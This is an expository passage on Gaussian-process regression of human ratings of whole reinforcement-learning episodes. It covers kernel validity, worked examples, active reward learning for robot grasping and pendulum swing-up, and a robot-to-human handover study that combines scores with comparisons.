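# Kernels over whole trajectories for Gaussian-process regression of episode rewards

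## Scoring whole episodes from a few human ratings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting and receiving scores. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to another state. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete run recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The agent chooses its actions by a rule, often a random one, called its policy. In the standard setting the agent receives a reward at every step, the sum of these rewards is the episode's return, and the agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected return.

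Outside games and simulators, a person often has to supply the scores. A car's passenger would have to score every situation the car was in and everything it did there. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, expect such a person to refuse or take too long. They also note that people testing an interface may grow impatient with the questions and give it a lower score as a result. It is easier to watch the whole episode and judge it once, as Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) point out for cars and robots in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. The single number a person gives a whole episode is its rating.

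Collecting even one number per episode becomes impractical when an agent produces far more episodes than anyone will watch. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, describe the same problem in language-model training and drug discovery, where data are plentiful and evaluations are scarce. They label a small part of the data, fit a model to the labels and use it to label the rest, though their labels apply to single steps. Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, did this with whole runs of a grasping robot. An expert rated some of the robot's attempts, and a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, predicted ratings for the others, with a variance for each prediction. All of such a model's predictions about unrated episodes depend on its kernel, a function k(τ,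 τ′) that specifies how strongly the ratings of two episodes τ and τ′ should vary together.

### One number for many steps

A rating of a whole episode doesn't identify the steps that earned it. Suppose an episode has four steps and the agent learns only that the return was 7. This gives one equation in four unknowns, and as Efroni and colleagues note, the step rewards cannot in general be recovered from the total. They therefore assume that each pair of state and action has a fixed average reward, count how often each episode visited each pair, and estimate the rewards by regularised least squares over many episodes. The assumption is reasonable when the score is a sum of step rewards. But a person's rating may depend on the order of events, or on one bad moment near the end, and then there may be no table of step rewards that reproduces it.

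Current methods often don't split an episode's reward into separate step rewards. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate a computer, assigns one reward to each run, and every step of the run receives the same credit in training, including useless clicks. It also averages its step scores instead of summing them, so a longer run gets no extra reward for its length. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies the case between scoring every step and scoring only the whole episode, with a score at the end of each segment.

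A Gaussian process on whole episodes does not divide the credit among an episode's steps either. It predicts one rating for the whole episode, so the learning method must be able to work from that alone. The method of Daniel and colleagues can, because it adjusts the parameters of a controller and needs only one reward per episode.

A rating can be treated as a class or as a number. Some systems use classes such as bad, neutral and good, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that the usual training loss for classes ignores their order, and tries regression on the number instead. Gaussian-process regression also treats ratings as numbers, so it assumes that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 8 to 9, which the rater may not have meant.

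### Prediction with a Gaussian process

The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables of which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Here, each episode τ has one random variable f(τ), the rating that the expert would give if perfectly consistent. The definition does not require τ to be a list of numbers. Two functions determine the whole process, a prior mean m, which is usually a constant, and the kernel k(τ, τ′), which is the covariance of f(τ) and f(τ′).

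Real ratings wobble. The model for the rating yᵢ of episode τᵢ is therefore

yᵢ = f(τᵢ) + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance β.

β is the rating noise. Daniel and colleagues estimate it along with the kernel's other free parameters, but a rater could also measure it by scoring the same episode twice.

Suppose the expert has rated n episodes, and τ∗ is a new one. Let K be the n × n Gram matrix with entries k(τᵢ, τⱼ), let k∗ be the column of kernel values between τ∗ and the n rated episodes, and let k∗∗ = k(τ∗, τ∗). To keep the formulas short, we subtract the prior mean from all ratings at the start and add it back at the end. Under the prior, the vector of ratings y has covariance K + βI, where I is the identity matrix, and covariance k∗ with f(τ∗).

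The prediction follows in a few lines. Look for weights w such that the leftover r = f(τ∗) − wᵀy has no covariance with y. That covariance is k∗ − (K + βI)w, and it vanishes when w = (K + βI)⁻¹k∗. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the ratings contain no information about r. Once the ratings are in, f(τ∗) is a known number wᵀy plus an unknown r of mean zero. So the posterior, the distribution of f(τ∗) after the ratings, is Gaussian with

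mean μ∗ = k∗ᵀ(K + βI)⁻¹y

variance σ∗² = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ(K + βI)⁻¹k∗.

The variance concerns the consistent rating f(τ∗). For the next noisy score that the person will actually write down, add β.

Here is one prediction by hand. Ratings run from 0 to 10, the prior mean is 5, the prior variance k(τ, τ) is 4 for every episode, and β is 1. The expert has rated a single episode and gave it a 9. A second episode has kernel value 3 with the first. The matrix K + βI is then just the number 4 + 1 = 5. The predicted rating is 5 + (3/5) × (9 − 5) = 7.4, and the variance is 4 − 3 × 3/5 = 2.2, a standard deviation of about 1.5. Other kernel values give other predictions from the same 9:

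| Kernel value with the rated episode | Predicted rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the rated episode itself) | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The model predicts 8.2 for the rated episode itself, because it attributes part of the 9 to noise in the rating. The bottom row shows an episode unlike any rated one. There k∗ is zero, so the correction terms in both formulas vanish, whatever the ratings were, leaving the prior mean and the full prior variance. This is useful when a robot does something nobody has seen before, since the model returns "5, give or take 2" instead of extrapolating confidently. But it helps only if the variance is used, because a learner that took only the mean would treat an unfamiliar disaster as a middling success.

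The variance formula doesn't include the ratings, so one can compute how much rating a given episode would reduce uncertainty about all the others before asking the expert anything. This makes the model useful for choosing which episodes to show. In their step-level setting, Zhang and colleagues warn that uncertainty can be large in states that no good policy visits, so they weight it by whether a state leads to high-value ones.

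A drawback of this independence is that ratings of 9 and 1 for two nearly identical episodes leave the same variance as ratings of 9 and 9, as long as the kernel and β stay fixed. Rating one episode repeatedly also reduces the variance for another only up to a limit set by the kernel. If the expert in the example keeps rating the first episode, the variance for the second falls from 2.2 after one rating to 2.0 after two, then approaches 4 − 9/4 = 1.75, because the kernel value between the two episodes is 3. People usually set a kernel's free parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed ratings under the model, or by leaving out one rating at a time and predicting it.

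All this takes little computation. According to *Regression*, the most demanding step takes about n³/6 operations for n ratings, or some 20,000 for fifty. With long episodes, filling in the Gram matrix is likely to take more.

### What a kernel must satisfy

A kernel has to be symmetric and positive definite. The second condition is that for any episodes τ₁, …, τₘ and any real weights c₁, …, cₘ,

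ΣᵢΣⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(τᵢ, τⱼ) ≥ 0.

The left side is the variance of the weighted sum Σ cᵢf(τᵢ), and a variance cannot be negative. Rasmussen and Williams call this condition positive semidefinite because it allows zero. Equivalently, no Gram matrix has a negative eigenvalue.

Similarities that each look sensible can together imply a negative variance. Suppose three episodes A, B and C each have variance 1, with covariance 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and zero between A and C. The variance of f(A) − f(B) + f(C) would then be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6. If the expert rates A and C with β = 0.1, the formula gives B a predicted variance of 1 − (0.81 + 0.81)/1.1, about −0.47. When B has covariance 0.9 with both A and C, the covariance between A and C must be at least 0.62.

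There are two common ways to get a valid kernel. The more direct one is to turn each episode into a vector of features φ(τ) and take the inner product k(τ, τ′) = φ(τ)ᵀφ(τ′). Lecture slides from Columbia University show that this kernel is valid because the double sum above equals the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢφ(τᵢ), which is never negative. Assuming that a rating is a weighted sum of the features, with independent standard Gaussian weights, gives the same kernel. Conversely, every positive definite kernel is an inner product of some features, possibly infinitely many.

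Each kernel ignores certain differences between episodes. If two episodes have the same features, the variance of f(τ) − f(τ′) is zero, so their consistent ratings must be equal under the model. Suppose the expert rates two such episodes 9 and 2, with the same prior and noise as before. The model then predicts 5.4 for both, with a variance of 0.44. Both predictions are wrong, yet the variance is lower than after a single rating.

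The other way starts from a measure of difference D(τ, τ′) and sets

k(τ, τ′) = exp(−αD(τ, τ′)),

where α > 0 controls how quickly similarity fades. Not every D will do. Say that D is conditionally negative definite if it is symmetric and ΣᵢΣⱼ cᵢcⱼD(τᵢ, τⱼ) ≤ 0 for all episodes and all weights that sum to zero. A theorem that Schoenberg published in 1938 settles the matter: exp(−αD) is positive definite for every α > 0 exactly when D is conditionally negative definite. Jayasumana, Hartley and colleagues (2014), in *Kernel Methods on Riemannian Manifolds with Gaussian RBF Kernels*, state it for an arbitrary non-empty set, as does *Quadratic Embedding Constants of Block Graphs and Characterization of Cactus-like Graphs* (2026), so it covers sets of episodes without any extra work.

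Suppose exp(−αD) is positive definite for every α > 0, and take weights cᵢ that sum to zero. The double sum of cᵢcⱼ(1 − exp(−αD))/α is then at most zero, because the constant 1 contributes nothing. As α shrinks to zero, this sum tends to the double sum of cᵢcⱼD, which is therefore also at most zero.

For the other direction, let τ₀ be any episode, and assume D(τ₀, τ₀) = 0, as for any measure of difference. Let g(τ, τ′) = D(τ, τ₀) + D(τ′, τ₀) − D(τ, τ′). For any set of episodes with arbitrary weights, we can add τ₀ with the weight that makes the total zero. The condition on D then implies that g is positive definite. Sums, products and limits of positive definite kernels are positive definite, so exp(αg) is too. Finally, exp(−αD) is exp(αg) multiplied by a factor that depends only on τ and the same function of τ′, so it is also positive definite.

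The squared straight-line distance between feature vectors passes the test, since for weights that sum to zero its double sum is −2 times the squared length of Σ cᵢφ(τᵢ). Putting this distance into the exponential gives the squared-exponential kernel, which Daniel and colleagues use. Many natural distances between sequences fail. *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) lists as failures most variants of the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another, and the Monge–Kantorovich distance, which is the least effort needed to move one pile of mass onto another.

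A distance D that fails the condition can still give a valid kernel at some values of α, but not at every α. Let D be 1 between episodes A and B, 1 between B and C, and 9 between A and C. With weights 1, −2 and 1 the double sum is 10, so D fails the condition. At α = 0.1 the kernel values are about 0.90, 0.90 and 0.41, and the Gram matrix is invalid. At α = 1 they are 0.37, 0.37 and nearly zero, and the matrix is valid. Jayasumana and colleagues know of no general result that describes the safe values of α in such cases, and they regard any restriction on α as a nuisance because the best value depends on the data. They also point out that the usual repairs, which flip or shift the negative eigenvalues, distort the information in the matrix.

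### Episodes as inputs

Most textbook kernels compare two vectors of equal length, but episodes are not vectors of equal length. We can illustrate the problem with three short episodes in which an agent walks between the corners of a unit square.

- The left loop visits (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (0,0).
- The right loop visits the same corners in reverse: (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), (0,0).
- The paused loop is the left loop with (1,1) recorded twice.

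The rater wants the left loop, a walk round the square that keeps turning left, and does not mind a pause on the way. They might rate the left loop 9, the paused loop about the same, and the right loop 2.

The left loop has five entries and the paused loop six, so they are not points in one vector space and have no straight-line distance between them. Cutting the paused loop to five entries does not help much. The left loop then matches both the paused loop and the right loop in three of five places, so an entry-by-entry comparison does not distinguish the rater's second favourite from the one the rater dislikes.

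Rewards attached to corners alone ignore the order of the corners. The left and right loops visit the same corners equally often, so such rewards give both loops the same total and cannot reproduce ratings of 9 and 2. Rewards for pairs of corner and move could, because the two loops leave every corner in different directions. Whether order matters depends on the rater. Rasmussen and Williams describe a kernel on text that counts words and ignores their order, and they report that it can be surprisingly effective for sorting documents.

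Pace raises the same question. In *Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances*, Toth and Oberhauser (2020) fit Gaussian processes to class labels of whole sequences. They point out that speakers pronounce the same word at different speeds, while in financial data the timing may be what matters. The rater of the loops ignores differences in pace, as a speech recogniser should, but someone grading how a robot handles hot soup may care a great deal about a pause.

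The expert rates episodes, so a kernel on episodes should not be confused with a kernel on policies. Different policies can produce the same episode. For example, a controller that turns left at every corner and one that plays back the fixed moves east, north, west, south both produce the left loop. A kernel that compares their parameters may treat them as unrelated, while any kernel on episodes receives the same input from both. A single policy can also produce very different episodes. If a policy tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to go left or right, a rating of 9 for one of its runs should not count as a 9 for the other. Efroni and colleagues make a related distinction between how often a policy visits each state and action on average and how often one recorded episode did, which are equal only in expectation.

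Daniel and colleagues compare their method with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to decide which input to try next. When applied to controller parameters, Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every controller it tries and has to learn a map from a large space of parameters to ratings. Their own model maps a short description of what happened in an episode to a rating, which is easier to learn and needs only occasional ratings from the expert. But while a model on parameters can propose any new controller for the robot to run, a model on episodes can't propose an arbitrary episode, because nobody knows which parameters would produce it or whether it is physically possible. The expert therefore rates runs that the robot has already performed.

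## Robot grasps rated by a person

Daniel and colleagues chose grasping because engineers have no reliable formula for a good grasp. Many measures of grasp stability exist, but robots have grasped better after a person guided the robots' hands through the motion than by following these measures. Demonstration has limits too, since few people could guide a robot's arm through a basketball throw. Judging a throw is much easier, so in this method the person only rates what the robot does.

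The method first appeared in the 2014 conference paper *Active Reward Learning*. In 2015 Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues published a longer journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, which added a pendulum task and a new rule for choosing which episodes to have rated. On the real robots, they fitted the Gaussian process to a person's ratings, while in most of the simulations they fitted it to the output of a formula with random noise added.

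### From a run to a few numbers

Each run starts in a context s, such as the position of an object. The policy π(ω|s) draws control parameters ω, such as the settings of a hand's joints, and the robot carries them out, producing a trajectory τ. A function φ that people write beforehand reduces the trajectory to a short list of outcome features, o = φ(τ). Daniel and colleagues' examples are the smallest distance to a goal and the energy used. The rating is f(o) plus noise, and the Gaussian process learns f.

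The kernel on episodes is therefore a kernel on their features:

k(τ, τ′) = θ₀² exp(−‖φ(τ) − φ(τ′)‖² / (2θ₁²)).

Here θ₀² is the prior variance of a rating, and the length θ₁ sets how far apart two outcomes can be before one rating is little help in predicting the other. With a prior variance of 4, two episodes have a kernel value of 3 when their features lie 0.76 θ₁ apart and a value of 1 when they lie 1.67 θ₁ apart.

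Since all features share the length θ₁, their units matter. If one feature runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second almost entirely determines which episodes count as similar. The usual remedy is automatic relevance determination, which estimates a separate length for each feature from the data. The 2015 article attributes the success of its simple features to this technique, although the kernel it gives has a single θ₁.

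For the simulated arm described below, the model's input is five features instead of 100 control parameters. The model therefore depends heavily on φ, but Daniel and colleagues leave the choice of good features outside the scope of their work. They assume good features have already been chosen, as people usually do when they write a reward function by hand.

### Numbers or rankings

Other methods at the time asked the expert to compare the newest run with the best one so far. Daniel and colleagues accept that people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones, but object that each comparison yields only one bit of information.

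Daniel and colleagues draw the opposing argument from psychology. Channel capacity is the amount of information that a person can transmit about a stimulus, and it determines how many levels the person can reliably tell apart. George Miller's 1956 review put it between 1.6 and 3.9 bits for stimuli that vary in one dimension, or about 3 to 15 levels. Capacity is higher for stimuli with more dimensions. Daniel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people did somewhat better when rating on a scale than when sorting into given categories, though the difference was not significant.

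With numbers, a rater can also show how strongly they prefer one grasp to another, by scoring the two 50 points apart or 1,000 points apart. A ranking would record only their order. Numbers also suit the Gaussian process, because the formulas for its mean and variance are exact when an answer is the true value plus Gaussian noise, and a choice between two runs does not have that form.

This is a reasonable case, but it rests on how much information people can convey in principle. Earlier studies found considerable noise in people's ratings of robot actions, which is why the model includes the noise variance β, and noise lowers the information in each answer. Neither the 2014 paper nor the 2015 article compares ratings with rankings in an experiment. The group later worked with preferences as well, in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*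 (2018), by Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues, again including Jan Peters. A Gaussian process can also learn from scores and comparisons together, so a designer does not have to choose between them.

### When the robot asks

Training alternates between the policy and the reward model. In each iteration the robot performs a batch of runs with its current policy, and the Gaussian process predicts a rating for each run. A policy search method then updates the policy. Daniel and colleagues mostly use relative entropy policy search. This method gives each run a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted rating relative to a baseline for the context, then fits a new policy to the weighted runs. It also limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. The limit matters because the ratings collected so far are informative only about outcomes near those the expert has seen.

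The policy search receives the posterior mean and nothing else. The variance affects learning only through the choice of questions, which goes as follows.

1. An acquisition function u(o), a formula that scores how useful each outcome would be to rate, picks the best outcome among all those the robot has produced, including the ones the expert has already rated.
2. If the winner already has a rating, the robot asks nothing more in this iteration.
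3. If it has none, the robot asks only when σ(o)/√β > λ, where σ(o) is the standard deviation of the prediction and λ is a threshold that the designer sets.
4. If the outcome passes, the robot repeats the run in front of the expert, adds the rating to its data, and starts again from the first step.

In the fourth step the expert rates a repetition, but the model stores the rating with the features of the original run. On a real robot the repetition can differ from the original run, and the model can only treat the difference as rating noise.

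Most of the experiments use probability of improvement as the acquisition function:

PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − f(o∗) − ξ)/σ(o)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, μ(o) is the predicted rating, o∗ is the best outcome rated so far, and ξ is a margin chosen by hand. In the earlier worked example, with prior mean 5, prior variance 4 and β = 1, set ξ to 0 and suppose the expert has rated one run 9. The rated run has a PI of 0.19, a similar run (kernel value 3) has 0.14 and an unrelated run has 0.02. The run with the highest PI is already rated, so the robot asks nothing. If the first rating was 2, the values are 0.75, 0.79 and 0.93, and the robot shows the expert the unrelated run, provided that λ is below 2. So after a success the robot asks nothing until it produces a run with a predicted rating nearly as high or higher, and after a failure it asks about a dissimilar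 run.

The algorithm table in the 2014 paper gives the test in its third step as σ/β > λ, while the text uses σ/√β. The tables in the 2015 article and in Daniel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Hierarchical Policies from Human Ratings* (2016), also have σ/β. The text must be right, because β is a variance and only σ/√β has no units. Under the table's formula, changing from a 10-point to a 100-point scale would cut the ratio to a tenth. In the simulated task described below, the noise has a standard deviation of 20, so β is about 400. A threshold of λ = 1.1 then requires σ to exceed 22 under the text's formula and 440 under the table's.

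A second discrepancy affects the meaning of λ. The 2014 paper computes the variance of the consistent rating, as in the formulas given earlier, but the 2015 article adds β to it. With β included, σ/√β cannot fall below 1, and λ = 1.1 lets through any outcome whose consistent rating has a standard deviation above 0.46√β. Without β, the threshold is 1.1√β. Both publications report the same experiments with the same values of λ, so anyone who reimplements the method should tune λ again.

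### A simulated arm with a programmed rater

The main simulated task is a flat arm with five links that has to reach a target. Each joint's movement has 20 adjustable weights, for a total of 100 control parameters. The true reward is 1000 minus 100 times the distance between the arm's tip and the target. Daniel and colleagues made the problem harder by describing each outcome through the five joint angles instead of the tip's position, so the Gaussian process had to learn how the angles determine the position. A programmed expert returned the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to an error of 0.2 units in the distance. They ran each setting ten times.

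All the acquisition functions tested reached similar final rewards, but they used very different numbers of ratings. The upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of σ(o) to the predicted rating, used many. Probability of improvement used the fewest and ended with a slightly lower reward than the others. Stopping as soon as the winning outcome already had a rating, instead of moving on to the next best outcome, also saved many ratings without lowering the final reward.

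The designer could use the threshold λ to trade the number of questions against performance. Performance stayed stable up to λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 halved the number of questions with a moderate loss in performance. Performance suffered more at 2, and a threshold ten times as large stopped the arm from learning the task. The learning curves looked much the same when a person replaced the programmed expert and set the ratings on a vertical bar on a screen.

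To test whether the features helped, Daniel and colleagues also ran Bayesian optimisation directly on the 100 control parameters, with the same acquisition function. After 50 ratings it had not found a good solution, and their own method was significantly better (p < 0.05). Comparing the methods by number of ratings is fair if the expert's time is the scarce resource, but their method uses more robot time per rating.

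The last comparison was with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The task was to move through one or two given points, with 20 control parameters. The demonstrations were imperfect, passing within 0.1 units of the points. The table gives the mean reward of the best policy after 5, 10 and 20 interactions with the expert, where an interaction is a demonstration for inverse reinforcement learning and a rating for the other method.

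| Task and method | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point, ratings | 995.2 | 999.2 | 999.2 |
| One point, demonstrations | 983 | 977.3 | 984 |
| Two points, ratings | 970.7 | 998 | 999.1 |
| Two points, demonstrations | 994.1 | 996 | 996 |

Demonstrations were clearly better with two points and five interactions. Ratings did better in every other setting, though by small margins on tasks that both methods nearly solved. Daniel and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive and works without demonstrations, and the results support both claims.

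### The real hand

The real experiment used a five-fingered hand with 15 joints, mounted on a robot arm. The robot had no camera and no information about the object. The control parameters were the positions of the 15 joints, and the features were the magnitudes of the fingertip forces, which the robot calculated from its joint torques. The object was a small cardboard box (7.5 × 5.5 × 2 cm) filled with metal bars, weighing 350 grams in all, so that the hand could not lift it with a sloppy grip or by crushing it.

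Each of the three trials had ten iterations of 15 grasps. The expert rated grasps from −1000 to 1000. The acquisition function was probability of improvement with λ = 3, which is stricter than the values that worked best in simulation. To measure progress, Daniel and colleagues afterwards labelled the grasps as failures (−1), stable grasps that turned the box (0) or stable grasps that kept its orientation (1), but they never gave the robot these labels.

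The robot learned to grasp the box in all three trials. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second, or 4 and 8 per cent of the grasps. In the third trial, the outermost joint of the thumb broke after about 80 grasps. The robot could no longer produce the forces that had earned good ratings, so its performance dropped and it had to find another way to hold the box. The new grasps produced forces unlike any the expert had rated, so their predicted variance was high and the robot requested more ratings, 27 in all, although it had no programmed test for a broken thumb.

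Daniel and colleagues compared the learned reward with a simple hand-written one that aimed at a certain total force across the fingers. With the hand-written reward, the robot picked up the box reliably by the end of two trials and in 10 of the last 15 grasps of the third, but it did not keep the box's orientation. With the learned reward it did, although no feature records orientation. The expert saw whether the box tilted and rated accordingly, so in this setup the level grasps must have had recognisable forces. Daniel and colleagues call their hand-written reward naive, and a careful engineer might have matched the learned reward using the same features.

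The next test was whether the ratings carried over to another object. The robot learned a reliable grasp of a wooden pestle using the six ratings from the first trial and no new ones. The pestle was 18 cm long and differed in shape from the box, so the hand needed other joint positions to produce similar forces. This was a single trial, with one new object that needed roughly the same forces as the old one. In a later thesis, Pinsler set out to learn several types of grasp because earlier work had learned a reward model for only one.

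The 2015 article reports that its authors served as the human experts in these experiments. They knew which features the robot recorded, so their ratings may have been easier to predict from those features than a stranger's. They leave ratings by non-experts and the effect of other kernels to future work. The experiments measure the robot's final performance, not how close the predicted ratings come to the expert's later ratings, so it is hard to judge the reward model separately from the policy search that used it. In the first trial, six ratings had to determine θ₀, θ₁ and β as well as the reward function.

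### Asking only when the answer would change the policy

Probability of improvement looks for outcomes with high ratings, and it goes on looking after the policy has stopped improving. The 2015 article proposes a rule that takes the policy into account, called expected policy divergence. For a candidate outcome o, the robot first computes the policy π̃ that it would adopt next with its present reward model. It then imagines that the expert gives o a rating R, adds that rating to the data set D to get D∗, refits the model, and computes the policy π∗ that would follow. The score is the expected difference between the two policies:

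EPD(o) = E[ KL(π∗(ω|D∗) ‖ π̃(ω)) ],

where the expectation is over the ratings that the model considers possible for o, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The robot asks if the score is at least κ, a threshold chosen by the designer.

An exact calculation would need many imagined ratings, each with its own refit and policy update. Two ratings are enough for a good approximation, one above and one below the predicted mean μ. An imagined rating equal to μ would be useless because it would leave every predicted mean, and therefore the policy, unchanged. Daniel and colleagues place the two ratings at μ + (σ − √β) and μ − (σ − √β), which leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the rater's noise.

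With thresholds set so that the simulated arm learned about equally well under both rules, expected policy divergence needed fewer ratings than probability of improvement. It triggered no more ratings after around 400 runs, when the policy had converged, while probability of improvement kept triggering them. Probability of improvement, the older rule, had been limited by the early stop described above and by a restriction to runs from the latest iteration. Without these limits it needed almost twice as many ratings, while the number for expected policy divergence hardly changed.

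The second test was a pendulum that hangs from a motorised joint. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the robot must first swing it the other way. The simulation used a single feature, φ₁ = −Σₜ(1 − cos(θₜ + π)), where θₜ is the angle at step t and equals 0 when the pendulum hangs down. A hanging pendulum loses 2 points at every step and an upright one loses none. Expected policy divergence did slightly better than probability of improvement with less than half the ratings. The programmed expert's rating was this same feature plus noise, so the reward model only had to learn that the rating equals its one input. The experiment therefore tests the rule for requesting ratings but provides almost no evidence about the kernel.

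A person gave the ratings on the real robot. The robot learned the swing-up in all three trials, with about eight ratings on average. In one trial, it learned to swing back and forth twice before going up.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) later tested expected policy divergence in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. They used small grid worlds in which a simulated expert scored single cells or compared two of them. Lindner's group had to extend the rule to these kinds of question, since Daniel and colleagues designed it for ratings of whole episodes. It found worse policies than their own method for the same number of questions. They explain that an answer can change the policy a great deal without bringing it closer to the best one. Their method instead picks two policies that could both be optimal and chooses the question whose answer should be most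 informative about the difference in their returns. In larger environments, they found that expected policy divergence took too much computation to run.

Lindner and colleagues also compared their method with a rule that uses the variance alone. In one task, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated short clips of its movement. After 20 ratings, the regret (the shortfall in return compared with a policy trained on the true reward) was 13.3 when the robot always asked about the clip with the most uncertain rating, 11.8 when it asked about clips at random, and 2.4 with their method. The uncertain clips came from all over the corridor, including parts that were irrelevant to improving the policy. The rule of Daniel and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it considers the variance only after applying an acquisition function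 that favours high ratings, but neither step can detect a missing feature.

### When the features leave something out

The pendulum experiment shows how designers repair features in practice. Some of the policies learned in simulation overshot the upright position before settling there. For the real robot, Daniel and colleagues therefore added a second feature, the kinetic and potential energy summed over the run, which separates runs with a preparatory swing from attempts to go straight up. They note that the right value for this feature is hard to specify but can be learned from a person's ratings. This is an advantage over a hand-written reward, but people watching the runs still had to notice the problem and think of using energy.

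The square walks from the earlier example show what happens when the features leave out something the expert cares about. Suppose the features are the final position and the number of steps. The left and right loops both end at (0,0) after four steps, and the paused loop ends there after five. If the expert gives the left loop a 9, with the same prior and noise as before and θ₁ = 1, the predicted rating is 8.2 with a variance of 0.8 for the right loop, and 6.9 with a variance of 2.8 for the paused loop. The expert would rank these two the other way around, since they dislike the right loop and would rate the paused loop about the same as the left one.

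More ratings would not correct this, because the right loop has exactly the same outcome as the left one and the algorithm counts it as already rated. If the robot walks the right loop first and gets a 2, it predicts 2.6 for the left loop and never shows the expert that walk, which deserves a 9. Measured forces are rarely exactly identical, but nearly identical forces cause the same problem. Once the expert has rated one of two such runs, the variance of the other's consistent rating is below β, so any λ of 1 or more prevents the robot from asking for a rating. Even with β added, as in the 2015 article, the ratio stays below 1.42, and the threshold for the real hand was 3.

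The broken thumb led the robot to ask for a rating because it changed the fingertip forces, which raised the variance. If the box had started to tilt while the forces stayed the same, the robot would have kept expecting high ratings and had no reason to ask for one. Occasionally asking the expert to rate two runs with nearly equal features would expose this problem, because a large gap between the ratings means either that the rater is very inconsistent or that a feature is missing. Once someone sees the problem with the loops, it is easy to fix by adding the number of left turns minus the number of right turns as a feature, which is 3 for the left and paused loops and −3 for the right one. A neural network can also learn features that nobody thought of, but it needs many episodes to do so.

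## Robot handovers scored and compared by people

A robot handing a water bottle to someone walking past must hold on long enough and let go in time, and nobody has a reliable formula for how smooth the handover feels. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) therefore asked the person taking the bottle, who could score the handover from 1 to 10, say whether it was better than another one, or do both. Kupcsik and colleagues fit a single Gaussian process to both kinds of feedback, whereas Daniel and colleagues had chosen scores over comparisons for their grasping robot.

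### One function behind two kinds of answer

Each handover i has a reward fᵢ that nobody observes directly. A score is that reward plus Gaussian noise of variance β, exactly as before. For comparisons, the study uses a likelihood from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Suppose the person perceives each handover with an independent Gaussian error of variance σ² and prefers whichever seems better. The difference between the two errors has variance 2σ², so

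P(i preferred to j) = Φ((fᵢ − fⱼ)/(√2σ)).

The probability is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.76 when they differ by σ and 0.98 when they differ by 3σ.

With the prior mean subtracted, the most probable rewards given all the answers are those that minimise

J(f) = −Σ log Φ((fᵢ − fⱼ)/(√2σ)) + (1/2β) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The first sum runs over the comparisons and the second over the scores. J is convex, so it has a single minimum, which standard methods find quickly. Kupcsik and colleagues omit the ½ that Chu and Ghahramani include in the last term. This must be a slip, because Kupcsik's paper also says that scores alone give ordinary Gaussian-process regression. Without the ½, a single score of 9 in the earlier worked example would give a prediction of 7.7 for that episode instead of 8.2.

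Comparisons skew the posterior, so it is no longer Gaussian. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the minimum of J. Its covariance is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ contains the second derivatives of the first two terms of J. The approximation also gives a formula for the marginal likelihood, which a designer can maximise to set the kernel's parameters and both noise levels.

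The table shows how each kind of answer changes the reward estimates for two unrelated episodes, A and B. The prior is the same as before (mean 5, variance 4), and β and σ are both 1. The values are exact.

| Answers so far | Predicted A | Predicted B | Variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B preferred to A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B scored 9 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| A scored 9 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
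| A scored 9, and B preferred to A | 7.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

A comparison alone pushes the two predictions apart and leaves their average at 5. Once A has a score, the same comparison raises the prediction for B towards that score. The model still predicts a slightly higher value for A, because it allows for the possibility that the person misjudged the comparison. For the second row, the Laplace approximation gives 4.25 and 5.75, so it understates the gap by about a quarter when there is only one comparison.

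### Learning to hand over a bottle

The robot was a seven-joint arm with a three-fingered hand. A depth camera tracked the person's hand and estimated its speed, which served as the context s. The controller had seven adjustable settings ω: four stiffness values for the arm, one number for how readily the fingers open, and two distances that govern how the arm follows the person's hand. Kupcsik and colleagues collected 40 handovers before the first policy update and 10 before each later one. They updated the policy with contextual relative entropy policy search, as Daniel and colleagues mostly did.

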